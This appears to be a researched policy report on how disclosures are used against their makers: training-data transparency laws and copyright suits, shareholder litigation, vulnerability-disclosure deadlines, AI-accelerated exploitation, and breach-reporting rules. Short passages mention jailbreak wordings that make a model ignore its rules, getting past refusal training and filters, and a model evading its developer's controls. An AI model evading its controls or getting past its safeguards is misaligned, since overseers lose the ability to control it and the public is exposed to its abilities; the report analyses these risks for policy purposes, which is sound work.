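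As originally proposed, the California bill AB 412 would let a copyright owner ask a developer which of her works it had used, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's New AI Bill to Require Copyright Disclosure of Training Data*. The developer would have seven days to reply with a complete list. If it didn't, the owner could sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and each further day without a reply would count as a new violation. Owners could then find out whether their works had been used without first having to find a public clue.

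### Meta's list of nine magazine issues

A September 2026 hearing showed why it matters whether someone can challenge an incomplete answer. Meta's list of the magazines it had used to train its AI contained only nine issues over 17 years. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that, after the copyright plaintiffs pointed this out, a federal judge in California told Meta's lawyer that the idea it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

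Meta gave this list to its opponents in a lawsuit. It wasn't a training data summary under AB 2013 or the EU's AI Act, and the judge's doubts don't show that Meta broke either law. But the hearing does show that a private plaintiff can take a suspiciously short answer to a judge, who can order the company to search again and punish it if it refuses. Someone who finds a thin summary on a developer's website can only complain to the state or look for grounds to sue.

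### Lawsuits by shareholders

Investors can sue a company for misleading them about any subject. A typical case begins with a reassuring statement in a securities filing or a call with analysts. Later events seem to contradict the statement, and the share price falls. Investors who bought shares between the statement and the fall bring a class action, claiming they paid too much.

Most of these suits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that the statement caused their loss. Under a 1995 law, discovery normally can't begin until the judge finds the complaint strong enough, so investors build their complaints largely from public statements, news reports and interviews with former employees.

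Shareholders can also sue over a warning that presents a risk as hypothetical when the company knows it has already happened. Facebook told investors in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to user data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data. Its shares fell when the full story came out in 2018. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue over the warning, but it didn't decide whether Facebook had committed fraud. The Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal in 2024 without ruling on it. A listed AI company could face the same kind of claim if it warned that its agents could break into other companies' systems when it knew that they already had.

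#### How many suits concern AI

Investors filed 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). They filed six in 2022 and seven in 2023. Of the 2026 suits, seven concerned the development of AI, five concerned data centres and four concerned infrastructure or hardware, with some suits in more than one category. All 15 included claims under Section 10(b).

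The AI cases made up 13% of the main category of suits, which excludes merger suits. But they accounted for $385 billion of the $529 billion (73%) that companies lost in market value when the alleged truth came out. The $385 billion reflects the size of the companies involved and isn't an estimate of what they will have to pay. In Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest says the imbalance shows how far a few large cases can drive the trend.

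Counts of new cases don't show how many have merit. Courts dismiss many securities class actions, companies settle most of the others, and juries rarely decide whether anyone lied. The figures also cover companies that sell chips or build data centres, so they don't measure how often investors use safety documents.

Safety documents could matter more if the leading developers list their shares, as Anthropic has taken steps to do. Investors might then claim that they relied on a statement in a developer's system card when they bought its shares. If the statement proved false and the company's value fell sharply when the truth came out, shareholders could claim billions of dollars, far more than the maximum penalty under SB 53.

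#### Suing directors over training data

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue a company's directors or executives on its behalf and any damages go to the company. In April 2026 a pension fund brought one against Adobe's leaders, building on the authors' copyright suits. SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) starts from Adobe's research on SlimLM, traces the training data to Books3 and accuses the leaders of knowingly adopting an unlawful strategy. The fund also quotes Adobe's code of conduct, which tells employees to confirm that the company has the appropriate rights before they copy books or databases.

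The fund points out that Adobe's shares closed at $354.66 the day after the first copyright suit and $264.67 the day after the second, a fall of more than 25%. This is weak evidence that the suits caused the loss, because eight weeks passed between the two dates and other news about Adobe and the software industry would have affected the price. The complaint also contains a basic error, attributing the case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion to a music publisher rather than to authors.

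A second derivative suit followed in June. Its plaintiffs claim that Adobe's executives misled investors about the content used to train the company's models, according to Daily Journal's *Adobe hit with derivative suit over AI training claims* (2026). In August, a shareholder made similar allegations about training data against Apple's leaders, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. None of these allegations has yet led to a finding against the directors.

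### Whether lawsuits enforce rights or discourage disclosure

Supporters of private lawsuits can argue that nobody else would uncover this kind of conduct. No American regulator checks AI developers' training data for copyright infringement, and AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition, and that the state's Department of Justice has asked for money to enforce it. An official could easily see that a developer had published no summary, but would struggle to spot a dataset missing from one. Only Meta's opponents in court, who had a financial reason to keep asking, obtained its server records.

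The opposing argument is that lawsuits punish companies for being specific. Meta and Adobe volunteered the names of their datasets, and authors traced those names to pirated books. A developer that had written only "publicly available text" would have given the authors much less to work with. American securities law creates a similar incentive. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main antifraud rule over a company's silence unless it makes something else the company said misleading. A company is therefore safer saying nothing on an optional subject than saying something incomplete.

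Companies seem to respond to this incentive when they describe training data, as Wan and colleagues pointed out, but nobody has measured how much detail they have withheld because of the suits. Secrecy also protects them less than it appears to, because facts that emerge in one case can support the next. Van der Sar notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted in litigation that they used books from shadow libraries. The three newer suits against Meta concern the same BitTorrent downloads that came to light in Kadrey's suit.

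The fear of lawsuits is a stronger objection to relying on voluntary disclosure than to requiring it. A developer that chooses to name its datasets takes on a legal risk that its quieter rivals avoid. A law that made every developer name them would remove that advantage. AB 2013 leaves it in place, because it makes every developer publish something but lets each decide how specific to be. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the statute as "modest on its face". A developer worried about copyright suits can comply with a list of broad categories, while one that names a dataset still gives plaintiffs a place to start.

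## How attackers use vulnerability disclosures

Hackers can learn from a security notice where to look for a weakness, just as an author can learn from the name of a training dataset where to look for her book. Software companies have published such notices for decades, so researchers know more about how attackers use them than about most other hostile uses of published documents.

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do things the program should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. Using a flaw this way is called exploiting it. A company that learns of a flaw usually writes a corrected version of the program, called a patch, and tells customers in a public notice to install it. Outsiders who discover flaws mostly follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the company first and publish the details after a fix is released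 or a deadline passes.

### Why a fix also helps attackers

Customers need to know whether they are at risk, so a vulnerability notice normally lists the product, the affected versions and how serious the flaw is. Attackers learn from it that the flaw exists, roughly where it is and whether it is worth their time. They can learn more from the patch, even if the notice is vague, because the patch changes the program at the place where the flaw was.

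Publication therefore starts a race between attackers working out how to exploit the flaw and customers installing the patch. Customers are often slow. A hospital may have to test an update before trusting it with patient records, and a small firm may not know that it runs the affected software. Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to have exploited (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

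### A simple model of the race

Suppose that N computers run the flawed program on the day the patch comes out, and that their owners patch half of the remaining machines every H days. After t days, N · 2^(−t/H) machines are still vulnerable. If attacks begin T days after the patch, the total exposure is the number of vulnerable machines on each day from then on, added together:

Exposure = N · 2^(−T/H) · H / ln 2

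The unit is the system-day, meaning one vulnerable computer for one day. N · 2^(−T/H) is the number of computers still unpatched when attacks begin, and H / ln 2 is the average time they stay unpatched after that, where ln 2 is about 0.693.

The figures below are an illustration with made-up inputs for 1,000 computers, except that the last row borrows the 87-day median as its half-life.

| Half-life of unpatched machines (H) | Start of attacks after the patch (T) | Machines unpatched at that point | Exposure in system-days |
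|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 32 days | 477 | 20,700 |
| 30 days | 1 day | 977 | 42,300 |
| 15 days | 1 day | 955 | 20,700 |
| 87 days | 1 day | 992 | 124,500 |

When attackers need one day instead of 32 to exploit a vulnerability, exposure roughly doubles. Customers can cancel the increase by patching twice as fast. If the number of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, exposure after the patch can't exceed about 43,300 system-days, so once attacks start almost immediately, attacking even sooner adds very little and only faster patching makes much difference.

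Attackers can do even more damage by starting before the patch exists. All 1,000 machines are exposed on each of those days, so attacks that begin a week before the patch add 7,000 system-days of exposure.

The model's single half-life is too simple, because some owners patch within hours and others never do. Vulnerable computers also may never be hacked, since attackers ignore most flaws.

### Attacks before and after publication

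Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots to measure how attackers respond to notices and patches. Honeypots are computers that researchers connect to the internet to attract attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact one, so attacks are much easier to identify than on an ordinary company's network.

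Fourteen honeypots recorded traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and counted the attempts to exploit each one. They classified the flaws as secret, published without a patch, or patched. They could study secret flaws in hindsight, because a flaw published in late 2003 was still secret when the honeypots recorded traffic in 2002.

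The honeypots received about 0.74 more attacks per computer per day on flaws that were public but unpatched than on flaws that stayed secret. When a company patched a flaw that was already public, attacks fell by about 0.48 a day. When the patch itself revealed the flaw, attacks rose by 0.25 a day, but that increase could be due to chance.

Patches also seem to inform attackers, since the first attack came after an average of 16 days for flaws published with a patch and 40 days for flaws published without one. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers develop exploits faster, but note that this is only worthwhile if attackers expect many users to delay installing the patch.

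The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. In one statistical model, patched flaws attracted more attacks than published flaws without a patch, the reverse of the simple comparison. With an adjustment for the time since publication and patching, patching a known flaw again reduced attacks, by about 31 a day. Estimates that vary this much suggest that the data are thin, and attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws.

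Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and probably overrepresent crude ones. They count attempts rather than successful attacks, so a recorded rise might reflect little harm if most people have already patched the flaw.

A later study compared full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, with more limited disclosure. According to a Temple University course summary, the study found that under full disclosure attacks began sooner and reached more targets, but the total number of attacks did not change. Earlier attacks are still worse for users, as in the model, because fewer people have installed the patch.

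### The theory of deadlines

Publishing a flaw may help attackers, but if only the company is told, it may not hurry to fix the flaw, since its customers suffer most of the damage from a break-in. Someone has to decide how long the company gets before the flaw becomes public.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled disclosure as a two-player game. A public body, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, sets a protected period during which it keeps the flaw secret. The software company then chooses when to release its patch, knowing when the flaw will be made public.

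In the model, a company left to itself usually takes longer to release a patch than is best for society. The public body can make the company move faster by shortening the protected period. Neither permanent secrecy nor immediate publication is generally best, because permanent secrecy removes the pressure on the company and immediate publication leaves users with no patch to install. A longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch.

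The threat of publication pushes companies to patch, so a deadline can succeed without anyone publishing an unpatched flaw. Earlier research that Arora and colleagues cite supports this part of the theory. It found that companies released patches sooner when disclosure came early and when the CERT Coordination Center made the disclosure. Companies lost market value after news of flaws in their products, which gives them another reason to patch.

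Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding flaws improved software too little to justify the drawbacks of disclosing them. His objection depends on how many flaws remain and how likely attackers are to find the same ones that researchers find. Both matter much more now that AI models search for flaws.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Computer scientists said there was "no security through obscurity", while military planners said "loose lips sink ships". The law professor Peter Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that each slogan is right in some conditions, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

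His two questions give four cases. The examples in the table are simplified.

| | Disclosure helps attackers little | Disclosure helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps defenders a lot** | Open source: programmers publish code and outsiders find its mistakes | Information sharing: a warning about a threat that many defenders and some attackers don't know about |
| **Disclosure helps defenders little** | Public domain: a street map that anyone can buy | Military: the position of hidden traps around a base |

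Swire's early draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but anyone who survives the fall, or watches someone else fall in, will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. Secrecy is therefore a better defence against a single attack than against repeated ones.

Attacks on computers are usually easy to repeat. Someone who buys a copy of a popular program can test it thousands of times at home and tell other attackers what worked, so the company can't expect to hide a flaw for long.

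Unlike a pit, a hidden camera can stay secret even after an intruder has passed it many times. Swire concluded that openness improves the security of surveillance less than that of other defences. An AI developer has a similar reason to be vague about exactly how it monitors users, even if it is open about the risks of its models.

Swire also considered who the defenders are. An army can tell its own troops about a weakness and order them to fix it, but a company that sells software to millions of strangers can't warn only the honest ones or make any of them install a patch. A public notice may be the only practical way to warn honest customers, even though attackers will read it too.

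#### Objections to Swire's account

The case for openness assumes that attackers learn little from disclosures, that disclosures lead to better defences and that those defences reach the people who need them. Swire accepted that all these assumptions can fail. He also compared the view that attackers already have all the relevant information with the strongest version of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that market prices reflect all information, including private information.

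The Shostack + Friends Blog objected that this overstates what supporters of openness have to believe. Information about flaws circulates in public, in restricted groups and underground, at different speeds, and on this view a notice does little harm if enough attackers already have enough information. This condition is weaker but hard to check from outside, because nobody knows how much information circulates underground.

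A company may also claim security reasons for a secret it keeps for business reasons. Swire's 2001 draft warned that companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, tend to hide more than is good for society. His later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treated security and business motives separately. California's SB 53 lists trade secrets and cybersecurity as separate grounds for redaction, but readers depend on the developer to say honestly which one applies.

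### How AI has changed the race

Google's security investigators track the average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the negative average means that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out.

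That trend is weak evidence about the harm notices do. Attackers who exploit a flaw a week before the patch can't have learned about it from the patch. A few flaws that attackers exploited in secret for months could also pull the average below zero, even if most attacks came after the patch.

Newer figures separate the two kinds of attack better. The Google Threat Intelligence Group studied flaws disclosed between January and August 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 to 10,740. Attackers exploited 141 of the flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group attributed the increase to rapid attacks using high-risk flaws and did not see a surge in previously unknown flaws. Its researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches, notices and old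 versions of a program than to look for new flaws.

The 141 flaws are fewer than 1% of those disclosed, even allowing for attacks that nobody detected. Most notices never lead to a known attack, but attackers now act much faster on the few that do.

Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe a campaign against print-management software that many schools use. On 31 August 2026, one person set several hundred AI agents to exploit two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The agents broke into a real organisation within four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so the attacker didn't need access to the most advanced systems. Ezra and Zhang wrote for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and investors in security companies benefit from dramatic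 cases, but the four-day delay between disclosure and attack fits the wider trend.

Google has found an AI framework built to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, November 2026). Attackers who once needed a specialist to interpret a patch can now automate much of that work.

Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpublished flaw well before the public patch, although he knew only roughly what it concerned. Open-source projects often tell a small group about a flaw in confidence so that its members can prepare fixes together, and one careless remark could now be enough for an outsider to find it.

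AI therefore changes both sides of Swire's comparison. If another model would soon find the same flaw, keeping it secret protects users for less time, which favours publishing. But a vague hint that used to be harmless can now lead an attacker to a flaw that nobody else has found, which favours saying nothing until a patch is ready. Both changes make it more urgent to produce the patch.

### Shorter deadlines in 2026

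Two of the organisations that find many flaws shortened their deadlines in November 2026. One of them, Project Zero, is a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. It had allowed companies 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for customers to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028.

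Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich argues that waiting to publish details after the patch is out gives users a false sense of secrecy. In the model's terms, T is already close to zero, so the team wants companies to reduce H.

Software companies persuaded Project Zero not to make the whole change at once. They said users would be at risk while companies improved their processes. They also feared that staff would fix the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible.

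Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's 90-day limit to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says different models increasingly find the same flaws, although it gives no figures. It will still normally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. So Anthropic still sees some value in withholding the details of a patched flaw, while Project Zero sees almost none.

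The organisations also disagree about whether deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic gives companies less time to fix the worst flaws. Project Zero sets the same deadline for every flaw, because severity affects how much damage a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both publish after seven days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

Both deadlines have exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a different schedule for critical infrastructure and other software that takes a long time to update. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says the team has made five exceptions in 12 years. They include Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that companies could not fix with an ordinary patch.

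Shorter deadlines put more pressure on the people who write patches, many of whom maintain free software in their spare time. Anthropic sends guidance with its reports, includes a patch where it can and offers some projects free scans by its models. If that help isn't enough, a 30-day deadline could expose users to flaws that nobody has had time to fix.

### China's 48-hour rule

A government can also require companies to tell it about a flaw before the public knows. Since September 2021, China has required companies doing business there to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them.

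The same regulations prohibit researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. Researchers also may not publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw. These limits keep unpatched flaws away from ordinary criminals, while the state receives nearly all of them within days.

Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced where the reports can go:

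1. The ministry must share them with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to cyberattacks.
2. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and passes data from it to partner organisations, which are meant to use it to protect their customers.
3. One partner is the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso connect with the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

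The Ministry of State Security has its own vulnerability database. Cary and Del Rosso found 151 security companies that supply it, with at least 1,190 researchers between them. The companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry "almost certainly" assesses these flaws for use in attacks. But the companies supply them under an arrangement separate from the 48-hour rule, so these numbers don't measure the rule's effect.

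#### How strong the evidence is

There is some evidence that the rule has led to more attacks. In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws and said the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge that less than a year of data does not establish a trend. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security held back critical flaws from its public database for use in hacking, which shows a motive but predates the rule.

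Membership lists and regulations show who can receive a report, but not what any recipient did with it. Hacking groups could also have obtained more unknown flaws by buying them or hiring better researchers. The partner organisations do defensive work too, and some companies may comply slowly or report as little as they can. Chinese regulators have tried to enforce prompt reporting, and in 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report a severe flaw in the widely used program Log4j.

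The Chinese government denies that it sponsors hacking and says the regulations are meant to get flaws fixed and make networks safer. That purpose is plausible, because a government can't easily protect its networks from a flaw it doesn't know about. But a vulnerability report is useful for both defence and attack, and outsiders can't confirm that officials use it only for defence.

The United States relies mainly on voluntary reports of software flaws to companies, but its agencies also keep some flaws for their own use. In 2017 criminals and foreign hackers used a method stolen from the National Security Agency in large attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. So a government that keeps flaws secret can endanger the public even if it never intended to use them against ordinary people.

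### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for products that contain software or connect to a network. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. The act sets a shorter deadline for a first report than China does, but requires reports on many fewer flaws.

| | China's 2021 regulations | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
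|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Flaws it discovers in its products | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| First report | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Later reports on a flaw | The 48-hour report is the main duty | Fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix |
| Main recipients | Industry ministry, which shares with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

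The European reports cover only actively exploited flaws, which makes them less valuable to an intelligence agency. At least one attacker already knows about each of these flaws, and defenders have an urgent reason to act. A company that finds a flaw itself and sees no sign that anyone has used it can fix it without telling the authorities.

While legislators were negotiating the act in 2023, dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. They warned that many government bodies would receive details of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and governments could use for surveillance. The final text lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries for good security reasons. That reduces the number of places a report could leak from, but doesn't stop a national government from using what its own team receives.

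The same concern applies to the incident reports that AI developers send to California in confidence. A report might describe how a model evaded its developer's controls before the developer has found a fix, and SB 53 doesn't bar an agency that receives the report from using it for its own purposes.

### Why a dangerous ability is not like a software flaw

Companies publish software flaws so that users can protect themselves. The notice helps attackers for a while, but everyone who installs the patch is safe from that flaw. When a system card reports that a model can help with cyberattacks, no patch removes the danger, because the ability to find weaknesses in a program is closely related to the ability to fix them, which many customers pay for.

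A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, block them with a separate filter or offer its full abilities only to customers it has checked. These measures don't remove the model's dangerous abilities, so someone who gets past them can still use those abilities. A patched flaw normally stays fixed, but the next model will probably be even more capable.

A specific method of getting past a safeguard is more like a software flaw. If a researcher finds a wording that makes a model ignore its rules, she can tell the developer privately and publish later. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then change the safeguard for every user at once, so H in the exposure model is close to zero, much better than for ordinary software. It is harder to find a remedy that also works when attackers vary the wording.

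Users of an open-weight model have their own copies. The developer can release a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it, and a user who wants the dangerous ability has a reason to keep the old one. H is then effectively infinite, and exposure keeps growing as long as the copies remain useful.

Disclosure deadlines also work differently for AI models. Project Zero can push a company to fix a flaw because a competent company can usually produce a patch in time. A developer facing publication of its model's dangerous abilities could strengthen its safeguards or delay the release, but it could not remove those abilities and leave the rest of the model intact.

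The defenders are also different. A software notice goes to the customers who run the flawed program, but a model with strong hacking skills can endanger hospitals, schools and software maintainers that have never used it. They can't change the model, but a warning about its abilities could persuade them to install patches faster.

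## How attackers use reports on breaches and hazardous sites

A vulnerability notice helps attackers because it names the flawed product. Governments also make companies report facts that are less obviously useful to attackers, such as a recent breach or the harm a factory accident could cause. American companies have opposed both kinds of report, arguing that criminals will read them.

### The SEC's four-day rule

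In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to file a public notice within four business days of deciding that a cyberattack is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company may make that decision weeks after discovering the attack, but must make it "without unreasonable delay". A companion rule requires companies to describe in every annual report how they manage cyber risk and who oversees the work.

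The SEC (2023) said investors were learning about attacks too late. In 2021 companies took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it. One study it cited found that in the three days after an announcement, share prices fell an average of 0.84% compared with similar shares, a loss of about $495 million per attack. Anyone who knew of the breach before the announcement, including the hackers, could sell the shares to investors who didn't.

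Companies had also reported few attacks under the older, more general rules. Of the 71,505 notices of major events they filed in 2022, only 35 reported a material cyber incident.

#### What the SEC removed after objections

The SEC had proposed a more detailed notice in March 2022 and received about 150 letters on it. Some commenters warned that a notice filed during an attack would tip off the intruder. Others feared that it would attract new attackers or give them a "road map". The SEC partly agreed and reduced what the notice had to contain.

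| Proposed in 2022 | Final rule |
|---|---|
| When the company discovered the incident, and whether it was continuing | The material aspects of its timing |
| Its nature and scope | The material aspects of its nature and scope |
| Whether anyone stole, altered or used data | Only if this is part of what makes the incident material |
| Whether the company had fixed the problem | No requirement |
| The effect on operations | The material impact on the company, including its finances |

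The SEC's rule also lets a company leave out technical details of its response, its systems or their weaknesses if disclosing them would make the incident harder to deal with. The US Attorney General can delay a notice for up to 30 days if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and can extend the delay by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a final extension of up to 60 days is possible for national security only.

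The SEC refused to let companies delay reporting an attack until they had contained it. It conceded that disclosing only that an incident had occurred might still tip off an intruder, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the remaining risk.

### The hackers who reported their victim

Attackers tried to exploit the rule before it applied to anyone. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV, also known as BlackCat, said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a Californian company that makes lending software for banks, and threatened to publish it unless the company paid. On 15 November the group posted screenshots of a complaint it had sent to the SEC, accusing MeridianLink of failing to disclose the breach within four business days. SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Files SEC Complaint Over Victim’s Failure to Disclose Data Breach* (2023) described the complaint as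 apparently the first of its kind.

AlphV had misread the rule. Companies did not have to comply until 18 December, and the four days would have started only once MeridianLink decided the incident was material, which it had apparently not done. AlphV dated the attack to 7 November, but MeridianLink said the attack happened on 10 November and was discovered that day. By the company's account, four business days had not passed even since the discovery. It also said it had found no evidence of access to its main systems and that the disruption to its business was minimal.

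The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton explained the group's likely motive in *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023). Fewer victims were paying ransoms, so criminals were looking for other ways to make refusal expensive, and a regulator's investigation can cost a company a great deal. The hackers probably did not want the reward the SEC pays some informants, because they would have had to identify themselves to collect it.

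The ransomware group AlphV used the legal duty to disclose as a threat against MeridianLink. MeridianLink had not made a filing that AlphV could learn from, so removing technical details from the notices or redacting them would not have stopped the group. Ransomware groups had threatened to alert regulators before the SEC rule existed, and the rule gave them a new version of that threat.

Although California keeps incident reports confidential, hackers who stole data from an AI developer could similarly threaten to tell the state that the developer had missed the 15-day reporting deadline. The threat would often be empty, because SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that data theft alone would rarely count. A publicly traded developer would also be subject to the SEC rule, which has a lower threshold.

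### The banks' campaign for repeal

In May 2025 five financial trade associations, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), asked the SEC to repeal the requirement to report incidents. In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), they gave six reasons, including that ransomware groups had "weaponized" the rule in multiple instances, and cited the MeridianLink case as an example.

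The same groups wrote to the SEC again in April 2026, asking it to repeal the annual disclosures as well. Their argument that disclosure gives attackers a "roadmap" applies mainly to those annual reports. In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the groups say that companies often describe the roles of the officers responsible for cybersecurity, which helps criminals impersonate those officers in fraudulent emails. They add that describing how a company monitors its suppliers could reveal weaknesses there.

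The groups undermine this argument in the same letter by complaining that annual disclosures have become so alike that investors learn little from them about any particular company. If so, attackers can't learn much either. A name and job title could still help a fraudster, but fraudsters can often find those on professional networking sites and companies' own websites.

The groups make a different claim about incident notices, that publicising an unresolved attack is "a gift for other threat actors" who want to exploit an open flaw or a company whose defenders are already overstretched. They cite no case in which a second attacker hit a company after reading its notice.

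The associations also object to the procedure for delaying a notice. A company has to contact the FBI or another agency and explain an attack it only partly understands while its staff are still trying to stop it, and the Justice Department must decide within days. Most state laws on data breaches give the police more power to delay a notice. The complaint is reasonable, but the SEC could address it without repealing the rule by making delays easier to obtain.

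#### Whether a notice helps in ransom talks

Four consumer and digital rights groups opposed the petition in Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). They argued that under the rule, hackers gain little by threatening to report an attack, because the company must disclose a material attack anyway and has nothing to report if the attack is trivial. Without the rule, criminals could demand money to keep a serious attack quiet. Hackers can also make stronger threats, such as publishing stolen data or shutting down the victim's computers.

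That reasoning assumes the company knows whether the attack is material. During ransom talks it often doesn't, and a complaint to the SEC could start an argument about whether the company took too long to decide. Erez Liebermann, a Debevoise partner who used to work in enforcement at the SEC, described another advantage for the hackers in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (2026). They know what they took but may not know how badly the theft hurt the company. If the company files a notice, they learn that it considers the damage material and can hold out for more money. Liebermann said attackers had explicitly mentioned the rule in negotiations.

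Liebermann's account is the best available evidence that criminals use the rule. Lawyers who handle ransom talks see things that researchers can't, but he defends companies in these cases, and his firm helped write a separate letter calling for repeal. He gave no figures for how often the tactic works.

#### Whether a notice attracts other attackers

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, told American Banker that calling the notices a roadmap "is a stretch". The rule doesn't require a company to say how the attackers got in or which flaw they used.

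Banking groups reply that AI has made even a bare notice of an attack dangerous. Anjelica Dortch of the Independent Community Bankers of America said that AI systems could monitor SEC filings, then automatically scan the systems of any company that reported an attack. The Bank Policy Institute said that in these conditions the four-day reporting limit "borders on irresponsible" (Roland, 2026, *US SEC should cancel 2023 cyber disclosure rules, banking group says*).

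American Banker contrasted this with a British assessment from 2024 and a Google report from January 2025, which found that AI mostly helped attackers do familiar things faster. The AI agents that attacked users of print-management software in August 2026 showed that both are now out of date. Programs already account for most downloads of annual and quarterly reports from EDGAR, so it would be easy to build one that watches for incident notices.

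But the agents in the August campaign had a specific product to attack and specific flaws to use, and an SEC notice need not identify either, though it does name a company in trouble. That name is less useful when scanning is easy, because an attacker who can test every bank has less reason to wait for one to report a breach. Attackers do learn from the notice that the company's security staff are busy, which could make the next few days a good time to attack.

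Researchers could check whether this happens by comparing later attacks on companies that disclosed an incident with later attacks on similar companies that were hacked but said nothing. American Banker reported that 29 companies filed mandatory notices in the two years after the SEC clarified the rule in 2024, and 50 reported incidents voluntarily in another part of the same form. The sample is small, and victims don't report every attack, but even a rough comparison would be better evidence than either side has offered.

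#### What investors would lose

The associations say investors don't need the rule because general securities law would still require companies to disclose important information. But investors usually can't sue over silence alone, so a hacked company that had said nothing misleading could often keep quiet until its next periodic report.

Banks would still have to tell their regulators in confidence. The same five associations lobbied Congress to renew a law that protects companies when they privately share information on cyber threats. Dalton agrees that private sharing, which gives defenders technical details, differs in principle from public notices, which tell investors about risk. He thinks the banks are wrong to treat one as a replacement for the other. Without the notices, investors would find it harder to judge how well a company manages its cyber risk.

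The rule may not be working especially well for investors either. The associations point out that mandatory notices more than halved in 2025, while voluntary ones rose to about 50 after the SEC's clarification. They take this as proof that companies will report incidents without the rule. Companies may instead have moved incidents they had not found to be material to the voluntary section, as SEC officials had told them to. They might also file fewer voluntary reports if they no longer had to think about the mandatory rule.

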